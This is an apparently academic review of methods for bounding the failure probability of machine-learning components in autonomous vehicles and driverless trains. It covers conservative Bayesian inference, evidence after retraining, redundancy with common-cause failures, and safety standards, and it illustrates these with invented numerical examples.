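| Assessment | No accidents, published | No accidents, recalculated | Two accidents, published | Two accidents, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
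| Single probability | 56.0% | 56% | 56.0% | 29% |
| CBI | 53.6% | 41.2% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| White-box model | 36.1% | 36% | 33.6% | 11% |

Some of the published figures appear to be wrong. The single-probability result is the same with two accidents as with none, although two accidents in 500 miles must reduce confidence in a rate below one in 500. The white-box result after two accidents is also too high for the stated priors. The CBI result without accidents puts the 41.2% prior confidence in a probability below 0.002 at the point 0.001. If that confidence is put at 0.002 instead, the test leaves it unchanged at 41.2%.

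Popov's main conclusion still holds after these corrections. Without accidents, CBI gives more confidence than the white-box model, so it is not conservative by that standard. Salako and Muhammad explain this in the same way as the effect of failure types, arguing that CBI would have been conservative if its model had included the operating conditions. After two accidents, CBI is by far the most pessimistic of the three. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) calls CBI too brittle for practical use for this reason.

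The white-box model also has weaknesses. It treats the 500 miles as evidence of how people will use the vehicles. If engineers deliberately chose difficult roads, the miles are poor evidence of future use, and the model will overstate the risk. It also assumes that accident probabilities in different conditions are independent, so a safe mile in the city doesn't lower the estimated probability of an accident on the motorway. Popov acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, since the same fault could cause accidents in several conditions. A single-probability model makes the opposite assumption and treats every mile as equally good evidence about every condition.

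### Establishing what would have happened

To record failure types, engineers need to know what the monitor should have done. If it allowed a manoeuvre, they can usually see from later sensor data whether the manoeuvre was safe. If it intervened, the data may not show what would have happened otherwise. For example, a vehicle that brakes and avoids a collision might have avoided it without braking.

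Engineers therefore have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, a process called counterfactual adjudication. Salako and Muhammad cite two examples. Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated drives without a safety monitor and replayed them with the monitor switched on. Schwall and colleagues used data from public roads to simulate the path a vehicle would have taken and how other road users would likely have reacted.

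Small modelling errors can change the adjudicators' verdict. In a log invented by Salako and Muhammad, the monitor intervenes when a vehicle is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second, and the adjudicators call this a false positive. Shortly afterwards, the monitor allows the vehicle to continue when it is 20.9 metres away and closing at the same speed, and they call this a false negative. The two cases differ by only 1.5 metres, which the vehicle covers in about a fifth of a second.

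Engineers use these reconstructions to judge whether each intervention was necessary, so errors in them mainly affect the number of false positives. Most false negatives can be identified from what actually happened, unless a later intervention or a human driver prevented the accident. Claims about missed hazards therefore depend less on simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume in their theorems that every label is correct.

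### Adding label errors and out-of-scope use to the claim

In their calculation for the stop-sign component, Kläs and colleagues account for label errors by assuming the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a dangerous failure. If t is the upper bound from testing and ℓ is the share of wrong labels, the bound on the failure probability becomes t + ℓ, however strongly label errors and classifier errors are related. For the invented classifier, a label error rate of 0.1% would raise the 95% bound from 1.94 × 10⁻³ to 2.94 × 10⁻³.

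They also account for use outside the intended scope. In the example, the scope is public streets in Germany, but the vehicle might cross into France, or Germany might change the design of its signs. Since no test can represent all such situations, they count every out-of-scope use as a failure, as in the earlier formula for untested demands.

Warnings during operation can offset some of these additions. Let u be the probability of out-of-scope use, d the share of missed signs for which the component gives a warning, and g the share of out-of-scope use that it detects. The full bound is then

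(t + ℓ)(1 − u − d) + u(1 − g).

An exact calculation would use (1 − u)(1 − d) instead of 1 − u − d, but the difference is negligible here. The table shows the highest test bound t that still meets the target of 0.002.

| Factors included | Highest acceptable t if all labels are correct | Highest acceptable t if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use, 0.05% | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
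| Warnings for 30% of missed signs | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Detection of 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Each row keeps the factors from the rows above it. In the first row, the wrong labels reduce the limit on missed signs in 100,000 images from 149 to 64. The 30% in the third row is a lower confidence bound, calculated from a test in which the component gave warnings for 85 of about 200 missed signs. The 49.5% comes from assuming that half of all out-of-scope use takes place abroad and that a satellite position check detects 99% of that half. Kläs and colleagues recommend more general detectors of unfamiliar images but do not count their effect in the calculation, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope.

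The last two figures in the right-hand column may be too high. They are based on the assumption that the component gives warnings for 30% of the failures hidden by wrong labels, but the 30% comes from failures that the labels revealed. Hidden failures probably involve harder images, on which the warnings may work less well. If the component gives no warnings for hidden failures, the last figure falls from 0.0015 to 0.0011.

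The share of wrong labels also has to be estimated from images that include signs the labellers overlooked. If developers build the test set from images labelled as containing a stop sign, they leave out the images in which a wrong label could hide a miss by the component. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating label errors from disagreement between labellers, but this does not reveal signs that all the labellers overlooked.

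The estimated probability of out-of-scope use relies partly on expert judgement, supported by records of where vehicles have travelled and how often signs have changed. It rises as roads, signs and traffic change. With correct labels, no warnings and a fixed target of 0.002, a test bound of 0.0015 can support the claim only while that probability is no more than about 0.05%.

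## Repair, retraining and evidence from earlier versions

A test record describes one version of a component. If the developers change the component in response to a failure, the assessor has evidence about a version that will never go into service and little or none about its replacement.

A correction to conventional code affects only the executions that reach the changed lines, so engineers know where to look for any new fault it introduces. Retraining a neural network adjusts the weights it uses to calculate answers, and most of those weights contribute to the answer for every input. Training a classifier on extra pictures of foggy roads can therefore change its answer for a picture of a clear road. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn against assuming that repairs to a learned system lower its probability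 of failure on demand (pfd), because successive repairs might only make it fluctuate.

### Three ways to treat the old record

The strictest option is to discard the record from earlier versions. IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this too severe, because small changes seldom reduce reliability radically. Discarding the record also means that every release needs as much testing as the first, and it removes evidence of past failures as well as successes.

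A second option is to keep the earlier test record as if the component had not changed, as Littlewood and Wright advised for repaired reactor software. This is cautious only if the repair or retraining did not make the component worse.

The third is to argue that the new version is probably no worse and to say how probable that is. Regulators already accept informal versions of this argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least as good as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) expresses the argument as ψ, the probability that the new pfd is no larger than the old one.

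### What a probability of improvement can support

Littlewood and colleagues use a joint prior, which assigns probabilities to pairs of values for the old and new pfd. The assessor states only a few beliefs about the pair, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) finds the least favourable joint prior that fits those beliefs.

In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³ and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. Before the new version is tested, its worst-case expected pfd is 0.11, because these beliefs allow an 11% chance that it fails every time. After 1,000 failure-free tests, this falls to 0.00104. Further tests cannot bring it below 10⁻³, because both versions might have a pfd of exactly 10⁻³. This limit disappears only if the assessor gives enough probability to the old version having no faults.

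They also warn against using the probability distribution for the old pfd as the prior for the new one. This can be optimistic even when the assessor is certain of an improvement. In another of their examples, the worst-case expected pfd after 100,000 failure-free tests is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, but using the old distribution as the prior gives 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. The change may have improved a poor version just enough for it to pass the tests. The old distribution doesn't account for that improvement, so the tests appear to rule out the poor version.

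Zhao and colleagues extended the approach in 2020 to confidence bounds and to test evidence from both versions. As before, the assessor believes with probability θ that the old version met an engineering goal ε, treats δ as the smallest credible pfd, and wants to claim that the new pfd is below b. If the old version passed N demands and the new one has passed n, both without failure, the lowest confidence in the claim is G/(G + H + K), where

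G = (θ + ψ − 1)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁺ⁿ,

H = (1 − θ)(1 − b)ᴺ⁺ⁿ,

K = (1 − ψ)(1 − δ)ᴺ(1 − b)ⁿ.

G represents two versions that narrowly meet the goal, and H represents two that narrowly violate the claim. K represents an excellent old version followed by a new one that violates the claim. The formula applies only when ψ is greater than 1 − θ; otherwise, the lowest confidence is zero.

The table applies it to the earlier invented example, where θ is 75%, ε is 10⁻⁵, δ is 10⁻⁶ and the claim is a pfd below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. A version assessed alone, with the same 75% belief about its own pfd, would need 20,509 failure-free demands to support that claim.

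| Failure-free demands on the old version | New demands needed, ψ = 99% | New demands needed, ψ = 95% | New demands needed, ψ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,100 | 23,300 | 30,500 |
| 20,509 | 3,100 | 11,100 | 25,200 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 8,400 | 25,700 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 13,400 | 31,500 |
| 500,000 | 34,900 | 53,400 | 71,500 |

The old record saves most of the testing if the assessor has 99% confidence (ψ) in the improvement, but at 80% the assessor would need less testing by ignoring the record. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for vehicles. After 69 million miles without a fatality on the old version, the new one needed no further miles if ψ was 100%, about 19 million if it was 99% and about 170 million if it was 80%. They argue that discarding knowledge may still be unwise. Assessment from scratch appears to need less testing because it assumes direct confidence that the new version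 met the goal, which the comparison between versions does not provide.

The bottom rows are stranger because the more successes the old version had, the more testing the new one needs. A long failure-free run makes it more likely that the old version was excellent. Under the stated beliefs, the change could have reduced reliability in exactly that case, so K comes to dominate the other terms.

### Improvement whatever the old version was like

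Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor is confident with probability ψ that the new version is no worse, whatever the old pfd was. The assessor also believes with probability θ, for each version, that it met the goal. As the old version's failure-free record grows, the lowest confidence in the new version approaches

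ψ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ψ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − ψ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This is the CBI formula for a single version with ψ in place of θ. In the invented example, a ψ of 95% would support the claim with almost no new tests if the old record was long enough, while a ψ of 90% would require about 8,300 new demands.

The stronger belief needs a reason that does not depend on how reliable the old version was. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. Unless the monitor itself causes failures, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so its pfd cannot be higher. Better development methods are weaker evidence, because they support only the claim that systems built with them tend to be more reliable.

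Retraining usually resembles the second case. If the old classifier was unusually good by luck, training again in much the same way will probably produce a worse one. The chance of improvement then depends on the old pfd, so unconditional improvement does not hold. That assumption would be much easier to defend if the only change were to add a simple monitor around the existing classifier.

Later work examines how much evidence from before a change should count. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, points out that standards allow such evidence without specifying its weight, and studies how far to discount it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines weighted earlier evidence with new evidence when a vehicle moves to a different operating environment. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change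 Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, also use prior confidence that the system has no faults, but no one could have that confidence in a classifier that has already made errors.

### Measuring whether a retrained version is better

Developers can estimate ψ by running both versions on new operational images. When the two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so people need to label only the images on which the versions differ.

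Suppose the invented classifier's retrained version is right and the old one wrong on 10 of these images, and the reverse is true on 7. With a uniform prior for the share of such images that favour the retrained version, the probability that the retrained version has the lower pfd is only 76%. If the split were 10 to 3, the probability would be 97%. The assessor should not then count the same images as new tests in the formula.

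### When the old version had failures

The formulas from Zhao and colleagues and from Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues assume that neither version failed. Littlewood and colleagues' approach can start from any confidence bound on the old version's pfd, including one calculated after failures. A simple form of the approach needs only addition, because the new version's pfd can exceed the bound only if the old version's pfd does or the new version is worse. The probability that the new version's pfd exceeds the bound is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of those two cases.

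For the invented classifier, the 99% Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is 2.28 × 10⁻³. If the assessor, after seeing those results, still puts the chance that retraining made the classifier worse at 4% or less, the new version's pfd is below 2.28 × 10⁻³ with at least 95% confidence. This argument does not lower the bound to reflect errors that retraining corrected. If the new version made only 5 errors on 10,000 fresh images, those images alone would give a 95% bound of 1.05 × 10⁻³.

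CBI gives a much harsher result. If the old version in the table failed once in its 20,509 demands and ψ is 95%, extending the worst-case argument to this record means the new version needs about 46,600 failure-free demands. The total for both versions is then about 67,100 demands, slightly more than the 65,160 required if the component had never changed. The worst prior assumes that the old version was either very poor or so good that its failure was very unlikely, and a belief that the new version is "no worse" rules out neither possibility.

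An assessor who discarded the record would need only 20,509 new demands. The number is lower because the assessor would be ignoring a failure. Discarding the record therefore needs a specific justification, such as proof that the fault is gone, and retraining rarely provides one.

### Reusing the test images

Developers often add the images that a classifier got wrong in a test to its training data, retrain it and repeat the test. The second result is not independent evidence, because the reliability formulas require test demands drawn without regard to how the component behaves on them, and the developers have retrained the component on images it failed in that same test.

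Suppose the retrained classifier memorises the 12 failed images and is otherwise unchanged. It now passes all 10,000 images, and the failure-free formula gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. If the old pfd was 1.2 × 10⁻³, the new one is almost the same, about four times the bound.

Removing the 12 images from the test would not help, because the old version succeeded on the remaining 9,988 and a similar new version will succeed on nearly all of them. Leaving the test images out of training is also not enough if the developers used the errors to decide what other data to collect or which settings to change.

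The old images remain useful as a regression test, which checks whether known errors have returned. A new bound requires a fresh random sample, or one that the developers set aside and did not examine.

### Choosing the best of several versions

A milder form of reuse occurs when developers train several versions, test them all on the same images and release the one with the fewest errors. That version may owe part of its lead to luck. If five versions all had the same pfd and their errors were unrelated, there could be a 23% chance that at least one of their five 95% bounds was too low. The version with the fewest errors has the lowest bound, so if any of the bounds were too low, the released version's would be.

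The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the versions. For k versions and an overall confidence of 1 − α, the assessor calculates each bound at confidence

1 − α/k.

With five versions, a 95% claim needs a 99% bound for each, because the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound is split among them. If the best version made 6 errors in 10,000 images, the upper bound on its error rate rises from 1.18 × 10⁻³ to 1.46 × 10⁻³. The correction is valid however closely the versions' errors are related.

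It assumes that the developers chose all k versions before seeing any results. If they study the errors of one version before building the next, different errors could have led them to build many other versions, which k does not include.

An independent tester can prevent this by keeping the images secret and reporting only whether each version passed. After a failed attempt, the developers learn only that the version failed, so their next version is the one they would have built after any failure. The correction then covers up to k attempts. For a failure-free test of a pfd below 10⁻³ at 95% overall confidence, allowing ten attempts raises the number of images required from 2,995 to 5,296.

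### Confidence bootstrapping

Developers of a new vehicle can start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping and calculate how much future operation a failure-free record can justify. They make claims about the probability of no accident over a limited period, which are easier to support than a claim of a very low probability of failure on demand (pfd).

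The simplest version starts with a probability P that the system has a pfd of zero. Suppose it has completed T demands without an accident and the operator plans another kT. If the pfd is instead some positive value q, let u = (1 − q)ᵀ be the probability that the system would have survived the first T demands. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of surviving the next kT as

[P + (1 − P)u¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P)u].

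CBI uses the value of u between 0 and 1 that minimizes this. With P = 90% and k = 5, the minimum is 94.0%, at u ≈ 0.69. After 1,000 trips without an accident, the operator can therefore be at least 94% confident of completing the next 5,000 safely. Because the result depends on the ratio k, the operator can justify longer periods of operation as accident-free trips accumulate.

The required starting confidence, P, is high. Bishop and colleagues find that, for 95% confidence, a P of 92% justifies further operation equal to five times what the system has already completed. A P of 82% justifies only as much as it has completed, and a P of 50% justifies a fifth of that.

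A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If the fleet stays the same size and k is 5, two accident-free months justify the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the period covered is (√(k + 1) − 1) times the time already elapsed. With the same k, one accident-free year then justifies about 1.45 more. Five years justify 7.2 more, or 5.8 if the manufacturer doubles production at that point.

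The calculation also requires that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think it suits simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines, where a well-verified safety monitor might have no dangerous faults. For consumer cars with frequent updates, it covers only the short periods between updates unless the manufacturer can show that each update did not reduce safety.

A single accident ends the process because it rules out a pfd of zero, which reduces the lower bound on confidence in future operation to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early operation, since an accident within the first 100,000 kilometres is a strong warning if the target is one serious accident in 10⁸ kilometres. But a vehicle that exactly meets that target has about a 10% chance of an accident in the first 10⁷ kilometres and a 50% chance in the first 7 × 10⁷, so the method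 eventually rejects acceptable vehicles too.

The argument still fails if it allows for a small positive probability of failure on demand (pfd). In an invented example, an assessor is certain that the pfd is at least 10⁻⁶ and 90% confident that it is no more than 10⁻⁵. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the probability of completing the next 5,000 without failure is at least 89%. If one of the 1,000 demands failed, this lower bound is 2.6%. An operator who has had an accident needs a different argument, based on either a much longer record or a criterion that permits a limited number of accidents.

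### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has a record long enough for such an argument. Zhao and colleagues put its total at more than 20 million autonomous miles in 2020. It has since driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and in its own published analyses the company reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

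With that much driving, injury crashes can be counted and compared directly, without a strong prior. A claim about fatalities is harder to support, because the frequentist calculation requires one unchanged version to drive 275 million miles without a fatality.

An average over many versions is weak evidence about the latest one. In a hypothetical case, earlier versions drove the first 90% of the miles with an injury-crash rate 80% below that of human drivers, and the latest version drove the rest with twice the earlier versions' rate. The overall rate would still be 78% below the human rate.

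Counting injury crashes separately for each version would help, but a worse version could take many miles to detect. Suppose the earlier versions had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles (also an invented figure). A new version drives 5 million miles, and the company investigates if there are seven or more injury crashes. A version with the same crash rate as the earlier ones would trigger an investigation 3% of the time, and a version with twice that rate would trigger one only 39% of the time.

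Extrapolating a trend does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the software. They consider such forecasts useful for planning further tests but unsuitable for safety decisions. Even when the disengagement rate is falling, the latest update may have made the car worse, and the forecast will not reflect this until failures occur. Disengagements also depend on how alert the drivers are and how much they trust the car.

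Waymo has also recalled its driving software to correct faults. After each such change, an assessor has to decide how much of the earlier mileage still counts as evidence for the new version.

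## From component failures to a system claim

Operational testing bounds how often one component fails, but a safety requirement usually applies to a whole system. A component that fails once in a thousand demands can belong to a system with a far stricter target, because many of its failures do not cause a system failure. Some errors are harmless, and others are dangerous only if a backup fails on the same demand. In the second case,

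system pfd = P(component fails) × P(backup fails, given that the component has failed).

If the component's pfd is 10⁻³, a system pfd of 10⁻⁶ requires a backup that fails on no more than one in 1,000 of the demands the component fails on. A backup that fails on one in 1,000 ordinary demands may fail much more often on the demands the component fails on.

### Dividing the target between components

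Engineers usually divide a system target with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. If any one failure is enough to cause the accident, they add the failure probabilities to approximate the probability of the accident. If several failures must occur together and are independent, they multiply the probabilities.

Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard and operability study, in which experts use guide words such as "no" and "too much" to look for ways the system could depart from its design. They link each cause to its consequences and build fault trees from these chains. They then work back from the tolerable probability of an accident to set a limit for each component. They expect engineers to try several allocations of these limits and to retrain the learned component, perhaps more than once, before every limit is achievable.

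In an invented example, an emergency braking system must miss no more than one obstacle in 100,000. Its designers allow half of that rate, one in 200,000, for the brakes and electronics and the other half for perception. A single classifier that misses one obstacle in 1,000 would fail at 200 times the rate allowed for perception. The designers therefore use two channels, each with its own camera and classifier, and the vehicle brakes if either channel reports an obstacle.

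### Charging a network's errors to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned model's errors like random hardware failures. In their SIL 1 example, where the pfd must not exceed 0.1, they allocate 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the learned algorithm.

Their algorithm sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measurement with a threshold. The measurements of each group follow a normal distribution, and the dangerous error is to call a "left" object "right". The probability of that error depends on the mean and standard deviation of the "left" group, which the algorithm has to estimate from a sample. Braband and Schäbe replace both estimates with unfavourable confidence limits, each of which is wrong with probability γ, and calculate the error probability α from these limits. The algorithm's share of the budget must then cover

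α + 2γ.

They choose an α of 0.025 and a γ of 0.0125, which together use exactly 0.05. The threshold must therefore be at least 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the "left" group, with the mean and standard deviation both at their unfavourable limits.

The term 2γ covers the case where one of the limits is wrong and the algorithm always fails. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that this gives γ a Bayesian meaning. The term also makes ordinary confidence levels too low for strict targets. A single 95% limit has a γ of 0.05, which would use the algorithm's whole budget even at SIL 1. At SIL 4, where the pfd must not exceed 10⁻⁴, the same division of the budget would require 99.99875% confidence in each limit.

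For the invented classifier with 12 failures in 10,000 images, the 99.99% upper bound is 3.1 × 10⁻³, so the system claim would allow 3.2 × 10⁻³ for the classifier's failures. A Bayesian assessor could instead use the posterior mean pfd, which is the probability of failure on the next demand. With a uniform prior this is only 1.3 × 10⁻³, and it already accounts for the chance that the pfd is much higher.

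The main objection is that a network's errors are systematic, since the same image always produces the same answer, and the standards allocate none of this budget to systematic faults. Braband and Schäbe reply that the standards require predictable behaviour, and that a learned model can be statistically predictable.

Their reply is sound for a single network, because demands arrive at random and so the network has a pfd. It does not justify treating two networks like two pieces of hardware. Two identical relays will probably wear out at different times, but if one network fails on an image, an identical network that receives the same image will fail too. Peleska and colleagues point out that EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling systems, accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults.

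### Two channels with shared failures

If the two channels of the invented braking system each have a pfd of 10⁻³ and fail independently, both fail on the same obstacle with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. This is well within the perception budget of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Hardware engineers often allow for common causes with a beta factor, β, the share of each channel's failures that also affect the other channel. If the remaining failures are independent and each channel has a pfd of p, the system pfd is approximately

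βp + [(1 − β)p]².

| Share of each channel's failures in common | Probability that both channels fail | Within the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| 30% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | No |

The designers can meet the budget only if common failures make up no more than about 0.4% of each channel's failures. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that beta factors for hardware typically range from 1% to 30%. If 1% of failures affected all channels, adding a third channel would help very little, reducing the system pfd only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. With independent failures, it would reduce the system pfd from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

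### Why similar networks fail on the same inputs

Bishop and Povyakalo cite experiments and theory showing that separately written programs tend to fail on similar inputs, for example because their specification contains a mistake. Networks have further reasons to fail together. Two networks that learn from similar data lack examples of the same rare objects and learn from the same wrong labels. Some images, such as those of a distant person in the dark, give any network little information. Adversarial images made to fool one network also often fool another that was trained separately.

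Failures can coincide even if the two training runs have no influence on each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a network produced by a given training process fails on demand x. Two networks from separate runs of that process both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ(x) and Var(θ) is its variance across demands. The networks fail independently only if every demand is equally difficult.

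Take two versions of the invented classifier that each fail on 0.04% of daytime images and 0.8% of night images. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ of all images. Multiplying their overall rates gives only 1.44 × 10⁻⁶. The gap would be far larger if all the errors came from the 0.2% of images with severe glare and each version failed independently on 60% of those. Both would then fail on 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ of all images, 500 times the product of their overall rates.

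When the two channels are of different kinds, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance. Designers can reduce the covariance by pairing channels that tend to fail in different conditions, such as a camera and a radar, since darkness does not affect radar. The covariance can be negative, and the pair then fails together less often than independent channels would.

Braband and Schäbe recommend a simple conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and can block it. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists similar arrangements, including checks against maps and satellite positions. A conventional checker may use the same camera as the network, though it does not rely on the network's training data.

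### Measuring joint failures

To measure joint failures, developers have to run both channels on the same demands and record each pair of results. Suppose two versions of the invented classifier process the same 10,000 images and each makes 12 errors. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint errors would be 0.0144, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 1.4%. Even one joint error would therefore be strong evidence of dependence.

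The absence of joint errors would be much weaker evidence of independence. At 95% confidence, the second version could still fail on up to 22% of the images that the first gets wrong, and the probability of a joint failure could be as high as 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 200 times the product of the two failure rates. To claim a joint failure probability below 10⁻⁶ directly, the developers would need about three million images without a joint failure. Redundancy may make the system much safer, but without separate evidence of independence, showing this takes just as much testing.

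Developers could try to show the more modest claim that the second version fails on less than 1% of the images that the first version fails on. For 95% confidence, they would need 299 failures of the first version, none shared by the second, which would take about 249,000 images at the observed rate.

Labelling only the images on which the versions disagree is enough to tell which version is better, but it misses joint failures, which are the ones that cause the system to fail. If both versions fail to detect a person, both report a clear road, so the image is not labelled. To find these failures, the developers also have to label images on which the versions agree.

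### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* applies redundancy to driverless freight trains. The system must miss no more than 10⁻⁷ obstacles per hour, the rate associated with SIL 3. The paper justifies this target by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. It covers speeds up to 120 km/h because its authors found no published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

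Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although the channels could instead use two differently trained networks. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The full system combines three modules, and the train makes an emergency stop unless all three report a clear track.

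The researchers used a fault tree and a Markov model to calculate how errors pass through a module. Faults in the sensors and voter hardly affected the result, so the module's failure probability was close to the product of its two channels' error probabilities. With an error probability of 0.04 per channel, a module misses 0.0016 of obstacles. The analysis assumes that an obstacle or degraded camera data occurs twice a day, which gives

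missed obstacles per hour = (2/24) × 0.0016ᵏ

for k independent modules. The last column of the table adds an invented assumption that 1% of each channel's failures affect every channel in the system.

| Modules | Missed obstacles per hour, all failures independent | Missed obstacles per hour, 1% of failures common to all channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
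| 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

If modules fail independently, two narrowly miss the target and three beat it by a factor of almost 300. If 1% of failures are common to all modules, three modules fail more than 300 times as often as the target allows. At two obstacles a day, the target allows about 1.2 joint failures per million obstacles. Common failures alone would reach that limit if they made up 0.003% of each channel's errors.

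The case for independence therefore has to be extremely strong. Peleska and colleagues argue that bad weather is the only common cause that separate hardware cannot remove, and that the cameras can recognise fog, snow or a sandstorm and stop the train. But milder conditions, such as dusk or a low sun, could make an obstacle hard to see in every channel without triggering this check.

The two publications propose a statistical test for the image-processing software. An algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If the sets are not independent, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Neither publication reports results from this test.

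Even a successful result would not establish what the calculation requires. Two channels could recognise a car by different features, one by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, and still both miss it in the dark. The test could also reject a good pair of channels, because both should rely on pixels that belong to the obstacle. Counting joint failures on labelled images would address the question directly, but showing that the rate is no higher than 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint failure.

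Redundancy of this kind also produces more false alarms. If each of the six channels independently gave a false alarm on 2% of images of an empty track, at least one would give one on 11% of these images. Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better channels, the train could follow the majority of three modules and avoid some unnecessary stops.

### A system bound from separate component tests

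Bishop and Povyakalo do not assume independence. They consider conventional software whose components have each passed a separate operational test. Their approach is useful when engineers cannot assemble the whole system for testing. At the Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C nuclear power stations, for example, only one component's hardware was available for statistical tests.

The method starts by listing the minimal cutsets, which are the smallest groups of components whose joint failure causes the system to fail. For each cutset, the assessor adds up the tests that its components have passed. If N is the smallest of these totals, the upper bound on the system pfd at confidence 1 − α is

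ln(1/α)/N.

To see why, let component i have a failure probability qᵢ and pass nᵢ tests. As with failure-free tests of different classes of demand, the results are compatible with the qᵢ only if Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α). In the worst case for the system, all failures occur in one cutset, whose components always fail together. Each of these components then has the same failure probability as the system, Q, so the condition becomes Q · N ≤ ln(1/α), where N is the total number of tests they passed. The tests add up because a test of any component in the cutset is also a test for the fault they share.

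Bishop and Povyakalo give examples with 3,000 tests in total and a three-component system that fails if at least two components fail.

| Software in the three components | Tests passed by each | Smallest cutset total | 95% upper bound on the system pfd (frequentist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Identical | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 3,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
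| Different | 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Different | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 200 | 1.5 × 10⁻² |

Using different software makes the bound worse, although it may make the real system more reliable. Identical programs always fail together, so a test of any one of them is evidence about all three. If the programs differ, two could share a fault that the third does not have, and tests of the third would never reveal it.

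The formula requires every component to pass all its tests, which a learned classifier rarely does. The worst case changes once components have failed. Suppose developers test the two channels of a braking system separately, on 10,000 different images each, and each channel fails 12 times. If the channels always fail together, the two tests count as one record of 24 failures in 20,000, which gives a 95% bound of 1.69 × 10⁻³. If neither channel had failed, the bound would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

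More tests at the same failure rate would lower the bound only towards 1.2 × 10⁻³, the rate for a single channel. Testing each channel separately does not show whether the other would have failed on the same images, so an assessor cannot use these tests to claim a benefit from redundancy. For larger systems, the derivation also assumes that components outside the worst cutset never fail. If even one such failure is observed, the assessor needs a new worst-case calculation or a joint test of the whole system.

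### What safety standards leave open

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour caused by AI components' systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", which include a network's wrong answers. Thomas and Conrad describe its guidance on system architecture as generic, so developers still have to work out a suitable design for each application. At the start of 2025, they found no universally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. The railway software standard EN 50716 mentioned AI but gave no guidance on certifying it, and a planned aviation standard, ED-324, had missed its expected publication date of late 2024.

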